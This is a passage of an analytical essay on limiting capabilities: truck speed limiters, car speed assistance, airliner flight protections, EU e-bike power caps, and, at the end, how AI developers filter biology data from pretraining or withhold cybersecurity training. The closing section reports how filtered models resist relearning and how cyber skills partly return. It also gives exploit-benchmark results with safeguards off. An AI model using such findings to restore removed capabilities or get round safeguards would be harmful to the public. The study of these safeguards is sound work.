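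The board also drew on two earlier surveys, in which 22% to 27% of respondents reported tampering, depending on the survey, according to the National Academies. This suggests that tampering is not rare, but it is a share of respondents, not of trucks. Answers also depended on whom the researchers asked. Most of the managers thought limiters had reduced crashes, though none supplied figures. In a survey by the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who mostly own their vehicles, 81% of drivers said they would rather work for a company without limiters, and their main concern was passing.

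For the federal study *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations*, Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues (2012) collected crash records from 20 US trucking fleets for 2007 to 2009. The records covered about 138,000 truck-years (one truck in service for one year) and 15,866 crashes. Reviewers who did not know which fleets had limiters picked out the crashes in which a limiter could plausibly have helped. They included only crashes on roads with a speed limit of at least 60 miles per hour, and left out those with causes such as ice, burst tyres and sleeping drivers.

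| | Fleets with limiters | Fleets without |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fleets | 14 | 6 |
| Limiter-relevant crashes per 100 trucks a year | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| All crashes per 100 trucks a year | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Fleets with average trips of 500 miles or more | 6 | 6 |
| Average driver safety score (lower is better) | 26.8 | 49.0 |

In a statistical model that allowed for differences between fleets, the rate of limiter-relevant crashes was 1.94 times as high without limiters (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.49). The difference in the overall crash rate was not statistically significant. Hanowski and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that fleets with limiters were just more careful, since careful fleets should have had fewer crashes of every kind.

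That isn't a good check, because the fleets counted crashes differently. Some recorded only major ones, while others included a mirror scraped against a building, so the overall rates are a poor guide to which fleets were careful. The fleets also did different work, with all six without limiters running long trips, compared with six of the 14 with them. Hanowski and colleagues had no mileage figures, so they had to compare crashes per truck. A truck on long trips probably covers more motorway miles in a year, and would have more motorway crashes even if each mile were equally safe.

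The reviewers also classed crashes in which a vehicle runs into the back of a truck as not relevant to limiters, although opponents expect limiters to cause these crashes. The study is reasonable evidence that limited trucks have fewer of the crashes that high speed makes likely, but it doesn't show whether they are hit from behind more often.

Ontario made limiters compulsory for nearly all large trucks at once, so the results depend less on which companies favour limiters. *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) compared the three years before 2009 with the three years after it. Among truck drivers whom the police judged at fault in a collision on a 100 km/h road, the share who had been speeding fell by 72.7%. Among other at-fault drivers on these roads, who had no limiters, it fell by 29.7%. Relative to the other drivers' share,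 the truck drivers' share fell by about 61%.

Some of that fall may have another cause. The evaluators found a similar effect on 80 km/h roads, just short of statistical significance, and took it as a sign that truckers weren't speeding there to make up time. But a limiter set at 105 km/h still lets a driver do 100 on those roads. If speeding crashes fell there too, perhaps police were less inclined to blame speed once they knew trucks had limiters, or perhaps companies had become stricter in general. The comparison group was also a poor match, because commercial vehicles exempt from the law had too few crashes to be used instead.

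Ontario did count the crashes that the federal study left out. *Evaluation of the Road Safety Impact of Ontario's Speed Limiter Legislation* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) gives the numbers for 100 km/h roads. Before the law, 951 of 9,485 truck drivers in collisions (10.0%) had been hit from behind, compared with 882 of 8,427 (10.5%) afterwards. Among other drivers the share rose more, from 18.6% to 21.3%. These numbers rule out a large increase for trucks, but not an increase of about a tenth. Overdrive's *Crash data before and after the Ontario province's speed limiter mandate* points out that the ministry did not look directly at many other encounters between trucks and cars. For example, the figures would not include a car that swerves round a slow truck and hits a third vehicle.

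Research on different speed limits for cars and trucks gives some further reassurance. Plonka and colleagues cite a ten-year comparison of US states that found no consistent safety benefit from giving both the same limit, and a study of 15 years of state data that found different limits had no significant effect on deaths. But a truck driver under a lower legal limit can still exceed it in an emergency, so these studies cover the effect of the speed difference, not the effect of losing reserve speed.

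Ontario's officers also checked the limiters of trucks they had caught speeding in 2014 and 2015. Of the Ontario and Quebec drivers stopped above 105 km/h, 48.2% had a limiter that showed the legal setting. Plonka and colleagues take this as a sign of tampering with other settings, such as the tyre size. This figure can't be applied to all trucks, because the officers only tested trucks that were already speeding. Still, the law had its measured benefits even though some drivers had bypassed their limiters.

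### The American rule that never arrived

In 2006, according to FleetOwner, the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, and the campaign group Road Safe America were among those who petitioned the US government to require speed limiters set at 68 miles per hour (mph). On 7 September 2016, two federal agencies proposed a rule for vehicles over 26,000 pounds (about 11.8 tonnes). They asked for comments on caps of 60, 65 and 68 mph, and estimated that a 65 mph cap would save between 63 and 214 lives a year.

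That estimate covered only crashes that would be less severe at lower speed. The agencies could not say how many crashes the rule would prevent or cause. In 2022 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) announced that it would make a new proposal, and received 15,638 comments. More than 15,000 contained objections, most often about the speed difference between trucks and cars.

FMCSA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) withdrew both the 2016 proposal and the 2022 plan on 24 July 2025. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (FMCSA and NHTSA, 2025) says the proposal lacked "a sufficiently clear and compelling safety justification". The agencies could not tell whether crashes would rise or fall overall. They expected automatic emergency braking to prevent some of the same crashes, and doubted that results from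 abroad would carry over to American roads. They objected that a national cap would undercut states that let trucks go faster than 68 mph, and cited the administration's orders on deregulation.

The agencies said they didn't know whether limiters make roads more dangerous or whether truckers often need the extra speed. Opponents can fairly say that the government failed to prove its case in nearly two decades. Trucking companies can still use the limiters that come with their trucks, and many do.

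### Cars: a limit the driver can push through

Intelligent speed assistance is meant to avoid the problem of a single cap. The car finds the local limit using a camera that reads speed signs, a digital map, or both. The European Union has required such a system on new models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024.

EU rules let the carmaker choose a warning sound, a vibrating pedal, a pedal that pushes back or automatic speed control, so a car that only beeps complies. The driver can always override the system by pressing the accelerator, and can switch it off until the next time the car starts. Objectors worry about drivers who need to speed to a hospital, but this remains possible in every new car.

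An override also lets drivers exceed a limit that the car has got wrong. Cameras misread signs and maps go out of date, and a car held to 50 km/h on a motorway by a misread sign would endanger everyone behind it. This is probably a better argument for the override than rare emergencies such as being chased, because drivers encounter wrong limits much more often.

But letting drivers override a speed limiter reduces its predicted safety benefit. According to press reports, British research predicted that a system drivers can override would cut injury crashes by 12%, compared with 29% for one they can't. Researchers at the University of Leeds had earlier predicted a 20% reduction for a simple system without an override, and 36% for one that also lowered the limit in bad weather or heavy traffic. All these figures come from models of how crashes vary with speed, and nobody has tested them on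 a whole country's drivers.

If 12% and 29% are about right, the override loses more than half the benefit, because it lets through about 59% of the misuse, compared with the 20% assumed in the last section's break-even example. To make up for that, emergency use of the override would have to prevent injury crashes equal to 17% of the present total. Nothing in the American crash data suggests that accelerating past the speed limit prevents anywhere near that many. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the harm from wrong limits, which would be worse without an override.

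In the main British trial, 79 people drove cars with speed limiters they could override for several months. They sped less while the limiter was active, but the drivers who most liked to speed were also more inclined to override it, so some of the benefit was lost. New York City began testing speed limiters on 50 of its own vehicles in 2022, with a button that gave the driver 15 seconds of extra speed. The city reported that the vehicles kept to the limits 99% of the time. That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because traffic in New York often keeps vehicles below the limit anyway, and city employees know that their employer is monitoring them.

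There are few figures on how often European drivers override the system or switch it off, even though it is now standard equipment. To learn how often people need the extra speed, someone would have to examine a sample of overrides and pick out the emergencies, because a simple count would also include drivers who were impatient or whose system had the wrong speed limit.

Some American states restrict only drivers who have already misused their cars' speed. Virginia passed a law in 2025, in force since July 2026, that lets courts order a limiter for people convicted of dangerous speeding instead of taking away their licence. Washington State's law, also passed in 2025, takes effect in 2029 and lets the driver exceed the limit three times a month. This allowance keeps nearly all the value of an override in real emergencies, since hardly anyone has more than three a month, but makes it almost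 useless for habitual speeding. The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't restrict drivers until they have done something bad enough to be caught.

### Aircraft: hard limits and soft ones

Airbus and Boeing made different choices about whether a pilot can exceed an airliner's limits. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so the maker can decide how the aircraft responds when a pilot tries to go past a limit. On an Airbus in normal operation, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets at most 2.5 g with the flaps up, and cannot bank beyond 67 degrees or pull the nose up into a stall. The controls on Boeing's 777 get heavier to resist the pilot, but one who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past the limit.

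Defenders of Boeing's approach often cite China Airlines Flight 006. In February 1985 a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The tired captain concentrated on the engine and left the autopilot on until the aircraft rolled over and dived. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet. The aircraft withstood about 5 g, twice what it was designed to bear in service, but lost parts of its tail. All 274 people on board survived. Defenders argue that a computer that limited the aircraft to 2.5 g would have flown them into the sea.

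The accident doesn't show that. The 747 was not a fly-by-wire aircraft, so it had no computer limit for the crew to override. The flight recorder registered the highest loads while the aircraft was still falling through cloud, well above the height at which the crew recovered, so it is far from clear that 5 g saved them. An Airbus with its protections working would also have resisted the roll that began the dive. The accident does show that the structure had a good deal of strength beyond its official limit. A hard limit at 2.5 g prevents any use a pilot could make of that margin.

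Pilots have also used control they would have been safer without. In November 2001 the first officer of American Airlines Flight 587 pushed the rudder pedals hard left and right after flying through another aircraft's wake. The tail fin broke off and 265 people died. The aircraft was an Airbus, but an older A300 whose rudder system allowed those movements.

Hard limits can also create danger. In 2008 a faulty sensor unit on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, sent the flight computers false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The computers twice pitched the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, and more than 100 people were injured. The pilots could not override the first plunge just by pulling back harder. A year later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, another A330. Without reliable speed data, the computers dropped the stall protection,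 which the crew then needed. One of the pilots held the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board.

We can't tell from accident totals which maker is right, because fatal accidents are rare and the two fleets differ in age, routes and operators. But some limits remove more useful capability than others. Past a certain angle, pulling harder reduces a wing's lift, so a limit just short of the stall removes almost nothing a pilot could use. A truck limiter set at 105 km/h removes speeds that the driver could still use and that other vehicles on the same road are travelling at. A limit far above any legal speed, such as Volvo's 180 km/h cap on its cars, is more like the stall limit, because very few emergencies require going faster.

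## What do e-bike power caps show about where a limit is drawn?

The European Union exempts a pedal-assisted e-bike from the approval process for motor vehicles if its motor has a maximum continuous rated power of 250 watts or less, cuts out when the rider stops pedalling, and fades out before the bike reaches 25 km/h, a speed many cyclists reach without a motor. The law treats such an e-bike as a bicycle, as CONEBI (2025), then the European bicycle makers' association, explains. Its owner needs no licence, number plate or motor insurance, and may ride on cycle paths. Most of the industry wants to keep the 25 km/h limit because riders get these benefits in return.

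The law therefore defines an e-bike largely by what it cannot do. Faster machines are legal under different rules. European Road Safety Charter's *E‑bike safety in Europe* distinguishes ordinary e-bikes from speed pedelecs, which assist the rider up to 45 km/h and which EU law classes with mopeds. An e-bike that stays within the limits spares its owner nearly all the paperwork of owning a motor vehicle, whereas a car with a speed limiter gives its driver few privileges that other drivers lack.

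### The same 250 watts, three times the power

The 250 W limit applies to rated power, the output a motor can sustain. The law does not limit peak power, and there is no accepted standard for how long a peak may last. According to road.cc, motors rated at 250 W tend to peak at up to about 750 W.

The difference matters most on hills. Suppose a rider puts 100 W into the pedals on a 10% gradient, first on an ordinary e-bike that weighs 110 kg with its rider, then on a loaded cargo bike of 250 kg. With typical tyre and air resistance, the speeds are roughly these:

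| Power from the motor | Ordinary e-bike | Loaded cargo bike |
|---|---|---|
| 250 W | 10 km/h | 5 km/h |
| 750 W | 23 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 850 W | 25 km/h (motor cuts out) | 13 km/h |
| 1,000 W | 25 km/h (motor cuts out) | 14 km/h |

Uphill, a motor working at 750 W more than doubles the speed of both bikes, though it can't sustain that output indefinitely. It can have the same legal rating as a motor that never exceeds 250 W. On the flat, the extra power hardly matters. The ordinary e-bike needs only about 95 W from its motor to hold 25 km/h, so a stronger motor just gets it to that speed in about 3 seconds instead of 8, if nothing is lost to friction.

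Makers have used this room. In May 2025 Bosch, one of the world's largest makers of e-bike motors, raised the peak power of its Performance CX motor to 750 W. The Avinox motor from the Chinese company DJI peaks at 850 W and can give 1,000 W for 30 seconds, according to BikeRadar's *Is the definition of an ebike about to change?*. Thirty seconds at 25 km/h covers about 200 metres, enough for a short, steep climb. Werner's *Neues E-Bike* introduced a 2026 model with "legal 750 watts" (in German) in the headline, although the figure in the law is still 250 W. Makers also compete on weight. In June 2026 Bosch brought out a hub motor in response to demand for lighter city bikes, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bosch sieht Trend zu leichteren E-Bikes* (2026).

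This is erosion by redefinition, in which a number stays the same while the products that meet it do more and more. A truck owner who enters the wrong tyre size also gets a faster vehicle with a legal setting, but he is cheating, whereas the e-bike makers are following the rules. According to Electrek's *750W e-bikes in Europe?*, nearly every e-bike motor in Europe is labelled 250 W or less. The label therefore can't help a buyer or a police officer tell a weak bike from a powerful one.

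The 25 km/h limit has not drifted in this way, because a speed is much less open to interpretation and anyone can check it on the road. Riders can buy a more powerful e-bike in a shop, but they generally have to break the law to get assistance beyond 25 km/h.

### The German proposal

ZIV, the German bicycle industry association, wants to close the gap. Its position paper, ZIV's *E-bikes* (2025), would keep the 250 W and 25 km/h limits and add three more:

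- at most 750 W of assistance, measured at the driven wheel
- at most four times the rider's own power, or six times at speeds up to 15 km/h
- a total weight of at most 250 kg, or 300 kg for bikes with wheels side by side

Under the second limit, a rider who produces 100 W gets up to 400 W from the motor, or 600 W at low speed. The limit is meant to keep the rider working, because with a high enough ratio, light pedalling becomes in effect a throttle, as Singletrack World's *Who loses out if new ebike rules are introduced?* (2025) observes. The European Commission's *Study on the assistance factor for cycles of sub-category L1e-B* (2019) describes an existing EU limit on the ratio, also four, for faster pedal cycles, though oddly the slower ones have no such limit.

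ZIV fears losing the exemption. Its technology chief, Tim Salatzki, predicts in BikeRadar's *A battle over ebike regulations is causing havoc in the cycling industry* that competition over power will lead to something like a motorcycle, which governments will no longer treat as a bicycle. Each maker gains from selling a stronger motor, but if governments end the exemption, the owners of some 16 million e-bikes in Germany may all need insurance and number plates. A limit on power at the wheel would also be easier to enforce than a thermal rating, because police can measure that power at the roadside with a portable test stand.

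According to ZIV (2025), more than 95% of the e-bikes now on sale operate well below 750 W. If so, the power cap would take little away from today's buyers. But it would also prevent little harm today, so the case for it depends on what makers would build next without it.

### Cargo bikes, weak riders and hills

LEVA-EU, a trade association for light electric vehicles, answered with an open letter signed by nearly 200 people, including employees of DJI and the bike maker VanMoof. BikeRadar's *Open letter opposing ‘restrictive’ ebike regulations gains 200 signatories from cycling industry* describes LEVA-EU's complaint that, under the existing rule, manufacturers can certify a 250 W bike themselves, but a 300 W bike has to go through expensive type approval, the official testing that motor vehicles need. Both figures are rated power, so the 300 W bike would need type approval even if its peak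 power were lower than the 250 W bike's.

LEVA-EU's manager, Annick Roetynck, argues that power is the wrong thing to limit. Two bikes with the same weight and speed have the same kinetic energy, whatever their motors, so they do the same damage in a collision. The physics is correct, but a stronger motor also makes a bike faster uphill. On the hill in the table, the ordinary e-bike does 23 km/h instead of 10, which gives it about five times the energy. This matters on a steep path shared with walkers, and much less in a flat city.

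The objection about older and disabled riders is stronger. ZIV's *Questions about e-bikes/EPACS* replies that the limits apply to the vehicle and not to the help that weaker riders get. But a fixed ratio of motor power to rider power gives the most help to the people who need it least. At low speed, a rider who can manage 50 W would get at most 300 W from the motor, while one who produces 150 W could draw the full 750 W. Above 15 km/h, a rider would have to produce about 188 W to reach the power cap, which is hard work for most people. For ordinary riders, the ratio is therefore a much tighter limit than the 750 W cap, although the public argument has mostly been about the cap.

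The two limits also affect cargo bikes differently. Roetynck warns that riders of heavy cargo bikes can fall over if they get too little support on a hill. With 100 W from the rider and 600 W from the motor, the loaded cargo bike climbs the 10% hill at about 9 km/h, which is slow but rideable. With 50 W from the rider and 300 W from the motor, it climbs at about 5 km/h, roughly walking pace, and a loaded two-wheeler is hard to balance at that speed. Hannes Neupert, who has worked on light electric vehicles since the 1980s, wants such bikes to climb at 15 km/h or more. On this hill, that would take a little over 1,000 W from the motor.

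ZIV answers that too much assistance can itself make a bike unstable, and that commercial cargo bikes above 300 kg and special vehicles for disabled people should have their own categories. Separate categories may well be the right arrangement, but they would have to exist before the new limits took effect. Otherwise, as LEVA-EU points out, vehicles outside the definition would need type approval. LEVA-EU would prefer a separate regulation for all light electric vehicles.

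LEVA-EU also warns that the limits would stifle innovation. ZIV says innovation has moved on to areas such as efficiency, sensors and materials, and the lighter bikes from Bosch are consistent with that. But neither ZIV nor its opponents can know which uses a stronger motor would have made possible.

Neupert proposes leaving motor power unlimited and regulating acceleration, with an assisted top speed that depends on how hard the rider pedals. A weak rider could then have a strong motor for hills without being able to accelerate sharply away from a traffic light. ADFC Thüringen's *Abgrenzung Pedelec/EPAC zu Motorfahrzeugen* (2026), a motion for a March 2026 meeting of the German cyclists' club ADFC, also proposed an acceleration-based scheme. It offered delegates test rides on bikes that could switch between the current rule, the 750 W proposal and the club's alternative. Test rides are a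 sensible way to compare the three, but they won't show how a rule works after makers have spent ten years designing around it.

### Does the limit protect Bosch?

Roetynck calls ZIV's proposal protectionism, and she and Neupert both single out Bosch, a ZIV member. The proposed limits are suspiciously close to the power of Bosch's own motors. Bosch suggested a limit of 600 W in January 2024, when its motors peaked at about that level. ZIV proposed 750 W in April 2025, and a month later Bosch raised its motor's power to exactly 750 W. The Avinox, a newcomer's product, is just over that limit.

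Salatzki replies that Bosch is one of ZIV's 140 members and that the association spent more than a year and a half reaching its position. When ZIV polled its members on the limits again, thirteen makers of drive systems took part, and every majority was above 80%. This is decent evidence that Bosch didn't dictate the result, but weaker evidence against protectionism, because established makers can agree to keep a newcomer out. Roetynck says the proposal failed to win a majority in an EU working group in November 2024. Her side also has an interest in the outcome, since some of the signatories work for the company whose motor would have to change.

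A limit can protect both the public and an incumbent, so a commercial motive doesn't settle whether the limit is a good one. AI companies that withhold their models are also suspected of commercial motives. A better test is whether whoever proposes the limit can justify the exact number without mentioning anyone's products. ZIV's main justification for capping peak power at 750 W is that the United States has used the figure for years. But Electrek reports that American e-bike motors commonly peak at 1,000 to 1,300 W, so the American limit clearly doesn't cap peak power, as ZIV's would. ZIV's position paper also has no crash data to show that 750 W is safer than 850 W.

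The EU has been slow to settle this. CONEBI's *Future European Regulatory Framework for eBikes in Progress to Support the Boom* (2022) describes talks with the European Commission in September 2022, with an impact assessment due in 2023. The 250 W rule is still in force, while BikeRadar reports that the industry now has until 2027 to redefine e-bike standards.

### Governments moving in different directions

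Elsewhere, governments have raised, lowered and kept their limits, often with the same worries in mind.

| Place | Power limit | Motor stops helping at | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 250 W rated | 25 km/h | Considered 500 W, then dropped the idea |
| New South Wales | 250 W rated | 25 km/h | Coming down from 500 W |
| Queensland | 250 W | 25 km/h | New police powers from July 2026 |
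| Ontario (proposed) | 500 W rated | 32 km/h | Two classes, no modifications |
| United States (three-class system) | 750 W | 32 or 45 km/h | States are separating e-bikes from electric motorcycles |

road.cc judged that the British proposal had little empirical evidence behind it, and few makers would have built a different bike for the British market anyway. The NSW Government's *E-micromobility Action Plan* gives a similar practical reason for lowering the cap in New South Wales, which is that it will then match other Australian states. Neither government changed course because of a finding that 250 W is safe and 500 W is not.

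Queensland has focused on enforcement. By 28 February 2027, e-bikes there must display a label showing that they meet the European standard. Police can already seize and destroy illegal machines, and fines for riding one start at $600. Labels are quick to check, but cheap imports may carry fake ones, for which the state has set a separate fine.

The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Modernizing Ontario's Framework for Power-Assisted Bicycles (E-Bikes)* relies less on watts. An e-bike would need an exposed frame and pedals that can propel it, and it could not have a platform for the rider's feet. Anything that looks and rides like a moped would have to meet the rules for motor vehicles. Rules about shape are crude, but a maker can't satisfy them by rating the same motor differently. The 500 W limit applies to continuous power, so it leaves the same gap as Europe's limit.

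The American disputes are mostly about much more powerful machines. In January 2026, after crashes and deaths had been rising, New Jersey passed a law that requires e-bike riders to have a licence, registration and insurance. It took effect in June. Bicycle Retailer's *PeopleForBikes meets with CPSC about concerns over e-motos, battery standards* (2026) reports claims by the dealers' association and a consulting firm, both interested parties, that dozens of bike shops have closed because of the law. The law is an example of what ZIV fears for Europe, that the authorities will stop trying to tell the machines apart and treat them all as motor vehicles.

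A California law signed on 30 September 2026 keeps e-bikes at 750 W and makes it illegal to market electric motorcycles as e-bikes (Bicycle Retailer, *California signs into law legislation to differentiate e-motos from e-bikes*, 2026). *Deadly e-bike crashes shaped 3 new California safety laws* (La, 2026) describes another law, which lets San Mateo County limit teenagers' access to e-bikes after fatal crashes there. In *Hans Rey is worried about the future of e-bikes* (Singletrack World, 2026), the mountain biker Hans Rey argues for a stricter definition than California's, with a limit of 750 W of peak power and no throttle.

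### Bikes with a second mode

Some e-bikes are sold within the legal limits but have a faster mode, which makers sometimes call an off-road mode, that the owner can switch on. This lets makers advertise the bike as legal even though it can go faster, and the owner takes the legal risk. CONEBI says a bike with such a mode is a motor vehicle under EU law, just as if the owner had fitted a tuning kit. New South Wales takes much the same view of bikes that only software keeps within the limit.

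CONEBI lists the penalties that the owner of a modified e-bike can face, depending on the country: fines, a criminal record for repeat offences, loss of the driving licence and loss of liability insurance. A dealer who supplies the modification may have to pay for injuries. CONEBI also warns that makers don't design the brakes and frames of these bikes for sustained higher speeds.

CONEBI has since merged into a new association, European Cycling Industries, which is asking the EU to ban the sale of tampering kits. *European Cycling Industries calls for EU-wide action* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the association's new technical benchmark for makers, which a bike fails if its owner can change the limits through ordinary settings or if its protection depends only on secrecy. The benchmark is stricter than the law in many places. A November 2026 news item listed beside *European Bicycle industry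 calls for ban on sale, application and use* reports that a company in Britain had to pay more than £8,000, or about £450 a kit, after admitting it tried to sell 18 unsafe conversion kits.

Nobody seems to know what share of e-bikes owners have modified. In a June 2026 white paper, European Cycling Industries (2026) concedes that consistent, comparable data on illegal e-bikes are not available for every EU country, and it wants the EU to collect them. In July, European Cycling Industries (2026) noted that customs officers had intercepted tens of thousands of smuggled "e-bikes" in single operations. Those seizures suggest a large trade, but they don't show how many owners of legal bikes later tune them, which a maker would need to know to judge whether a lock is working.

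### Which machines are hurting people?

The injury figures have a similar gap, because a hospital or police force may record both pedal-assist bikes and electric motorcycles as "e-bike". A rise in injuries could then come entirely from the motorcycles. A strong pedal-assist bike peaks at about 1,000 W, while the electric motorcycles that some sellers call e-bikes peak at 12,500 W or more, according to Singletrack World. PeopleForBikes, an American industry group, says such motorcycles can reach 60 miles per hour (97 km/h). At that speed, one has about 15 times the kinetic energy of an equally heavy bike at 25 km/h.

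Fast machines seem to account for a good part of the problem. The Mineta Transportation Institute's study for California identified illegal, over-powered devices as a key problem. Salatzki blames a rise in Dutch accidents on fatbikes, moped-styled e-bikes that can often exceed 25 km/h. He concludes, oddly, that stricter rules for all e-bikes would help because the illegal ones are hard to single out. Many fatbikes already break the 25 km/h limit, and adding a power limit would do nothing about them unless the police could enforce it more easily. Easier enforcement is the better argument for measuring power at the wheel.

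The same goes for a government that responds to a bad year by cutting its cap from 500 W to 250 W. Riders of legal bikes lose some help on hills, but a 12,500 W motorcycle was already illegal under the old cap. PeopleForBikes expects California's new law to improve the crash records. If those records separate legal e-bikes from other vehicles and note the motor's peak power, they could eventually show whether injuries rise as peak power increases from 500 to 1,000 W, the range ZIV and LEVA-EU are arguing about.

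## How can an AI developer leave a capability out, and does it stay out?

A bicycle maker can make an e-bike weaker by fitting a smaller motor, but an AI model has no comparable part to replace. Its skills depend on billions of weights that nobody set by hand, so a developer who wants to leave out a skill has to change either the training that produces the weights or the software around the finished model.

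Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model picks up most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the developer has it practise tasks such as programming and teaches it to behave as an assistant. A developer can limit a capability by keeping related documents out of pretraining, keeping a class of tasks out of post-training, trying to train the skill away afterwards, teaching the model to refuse, or inspecting requests before the model answers them. The later the developer acts, the more of the skill usually stays in the model's weights.

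### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch to find out what happens when a subject is missing from a model's training text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full collection of text and the others on the same collection without the documents that a filter had flagged for dual-use biology, such as work on making viruses spread more easily.

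The full filter has two steps. A program first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Around 92% of the documents passed this check. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, which decided which ones to drop. Because looking up words takes little computation and the classifier processed so few documents, the whole filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training the model took.

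O'Brien and colleagues also tried removing every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This cruder filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them presumably harmless. A stricter filter catches more of the dangerous text but, like a lower speed or power cap, also takes away more of what ordinary users would want.

The researchers measured the result with a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon maker would need. A model that always picks the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing, and this flaw would have made any filter look less effective than it is. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model cannot compare the choices. On the harder version, the filtered models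 did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or subjects other than biology.

More surprisingly, the filtered models were still resistant to learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the risky text. In earlier work, safeguards that developers add after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps, and often sooner.

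That is good evidence that the knowledge was absent, since a model whose knowledge is only suppressed usually relearns it fast. It is weaker evidence that omission would stop a determined opponent. The 300 million tokens are about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data, and a government or a large company could train on far more, so omission makes the capability harder to restore but doesn't make it impossible.

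A filtered model can also use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave models the relevant abstract with each question. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well, because filtering had removed knowledge of the subject but not the ability to read and reason. A model with a search tool may therefore find part of what its developer left out.

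O'Brien and colleagues argue that a search tool adds little danger because the user could have run the same search. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a capable model that can read 200 papers in an afternoon and work out how they fit together, which few users could do themselves.

This weakness could be useful for a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer could keep dual-use knowledge out of the weights, store it in a separate database, and let the model look it up only for vetted users, such as virologists with the right credentials.

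Teaching a model false biology brought no clear gain over filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had expected it to protect a model better than teaching it no biology, so they had another AI model rewrite the risky documents with errors and mixed the results into training. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

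By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their own training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The published evidence therefore comes from models much weaker than the ones people worry about. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and ordinary biology left in its training data, and an experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights can't show whether it would.

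Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Facts about dangerous viruses are concentrated in a fairly small number of papers, so a developer can remove those papers and keep nearly everything else. But the skill of finding flaws in software comes largely from understanding software, so a filter that removed everything relevant would leave a model that couldn't program, and programming is a large part of what customers pay for.

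### Not training on a class of tasks

For skills like that, a developer can keep the documents but leave out the practice. Anthropic has tried this with cybersecurity in several Claude models and has published test results that show what happened.

The first attempt was Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Anthropic reported that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them without affecting other skills. The announcement doesn't describe the method. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although it was notably better at software engineering. This could mean that the reduction partly worked, or that the upgrade happened to help less with security. The only way to tell would be to compare the model with a version of Opus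 4.7 that was trained normally.

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from its next two models, Opus 4.8 (released in May) and Opus 5 (released in July). The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the document of test results that Anthropic published with it, confirms that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks.

The system card compares these models with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for security work at the time. In one of the tests, OSS-Fuzz, the model gets an up-to-date program and a starting point, with no hint about where the flaw is. The test has about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets partial credit for crashing the program in a way that reveals a memory error, and full marks for writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the program. All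 the results below are for models with their safeguards switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: working exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench (Chrome's JavaScript engine): complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
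| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many targets as Opus 4.8, though Anthropic had not set out to teach it the skill. Out of 830 targets, it found flaws in only about five fewer than Mythos 5. Its general ability had restored nearly all of this part of the omitted skill.

It brought back less of the ability to build exploits. The OSS-Fuzz result of 4 against 13 is weak evidence on its own, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20. The Firefox test is more convincing. The models start from crashes that an earlier model had already found, so the test mostly measures exploitation. Opus 5 succeeded in 52% of attempts, compared with 88% for Mythos 5.

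A plausible reason for the difference is that finding a flaw draws on the same skills as good programming. A model has to read unfamiliar code, follow the data through it, and notice a case that the programmer forgot. Anthropic made Opus 5 much better at coding, so it got better at finding flaws too. Exploiting a flaw takes a long series of more specialised steps that ordinary programming gives little practice in. If this is right, the first parts of an omitted skill to come back are the ones closest to what the developer trained.

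SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the gap in exploits as intended. Opus 5 equals or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests, which gives that account some support, since a gap mainly in exploitation is roughly what an omission should produce. But the two models differ in more than their cyber training, and Anthropic still rates Mythos 5 as more capable overall, so some of the gap may have other causes. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the cyber tasks and once without, which is expensive at this size.

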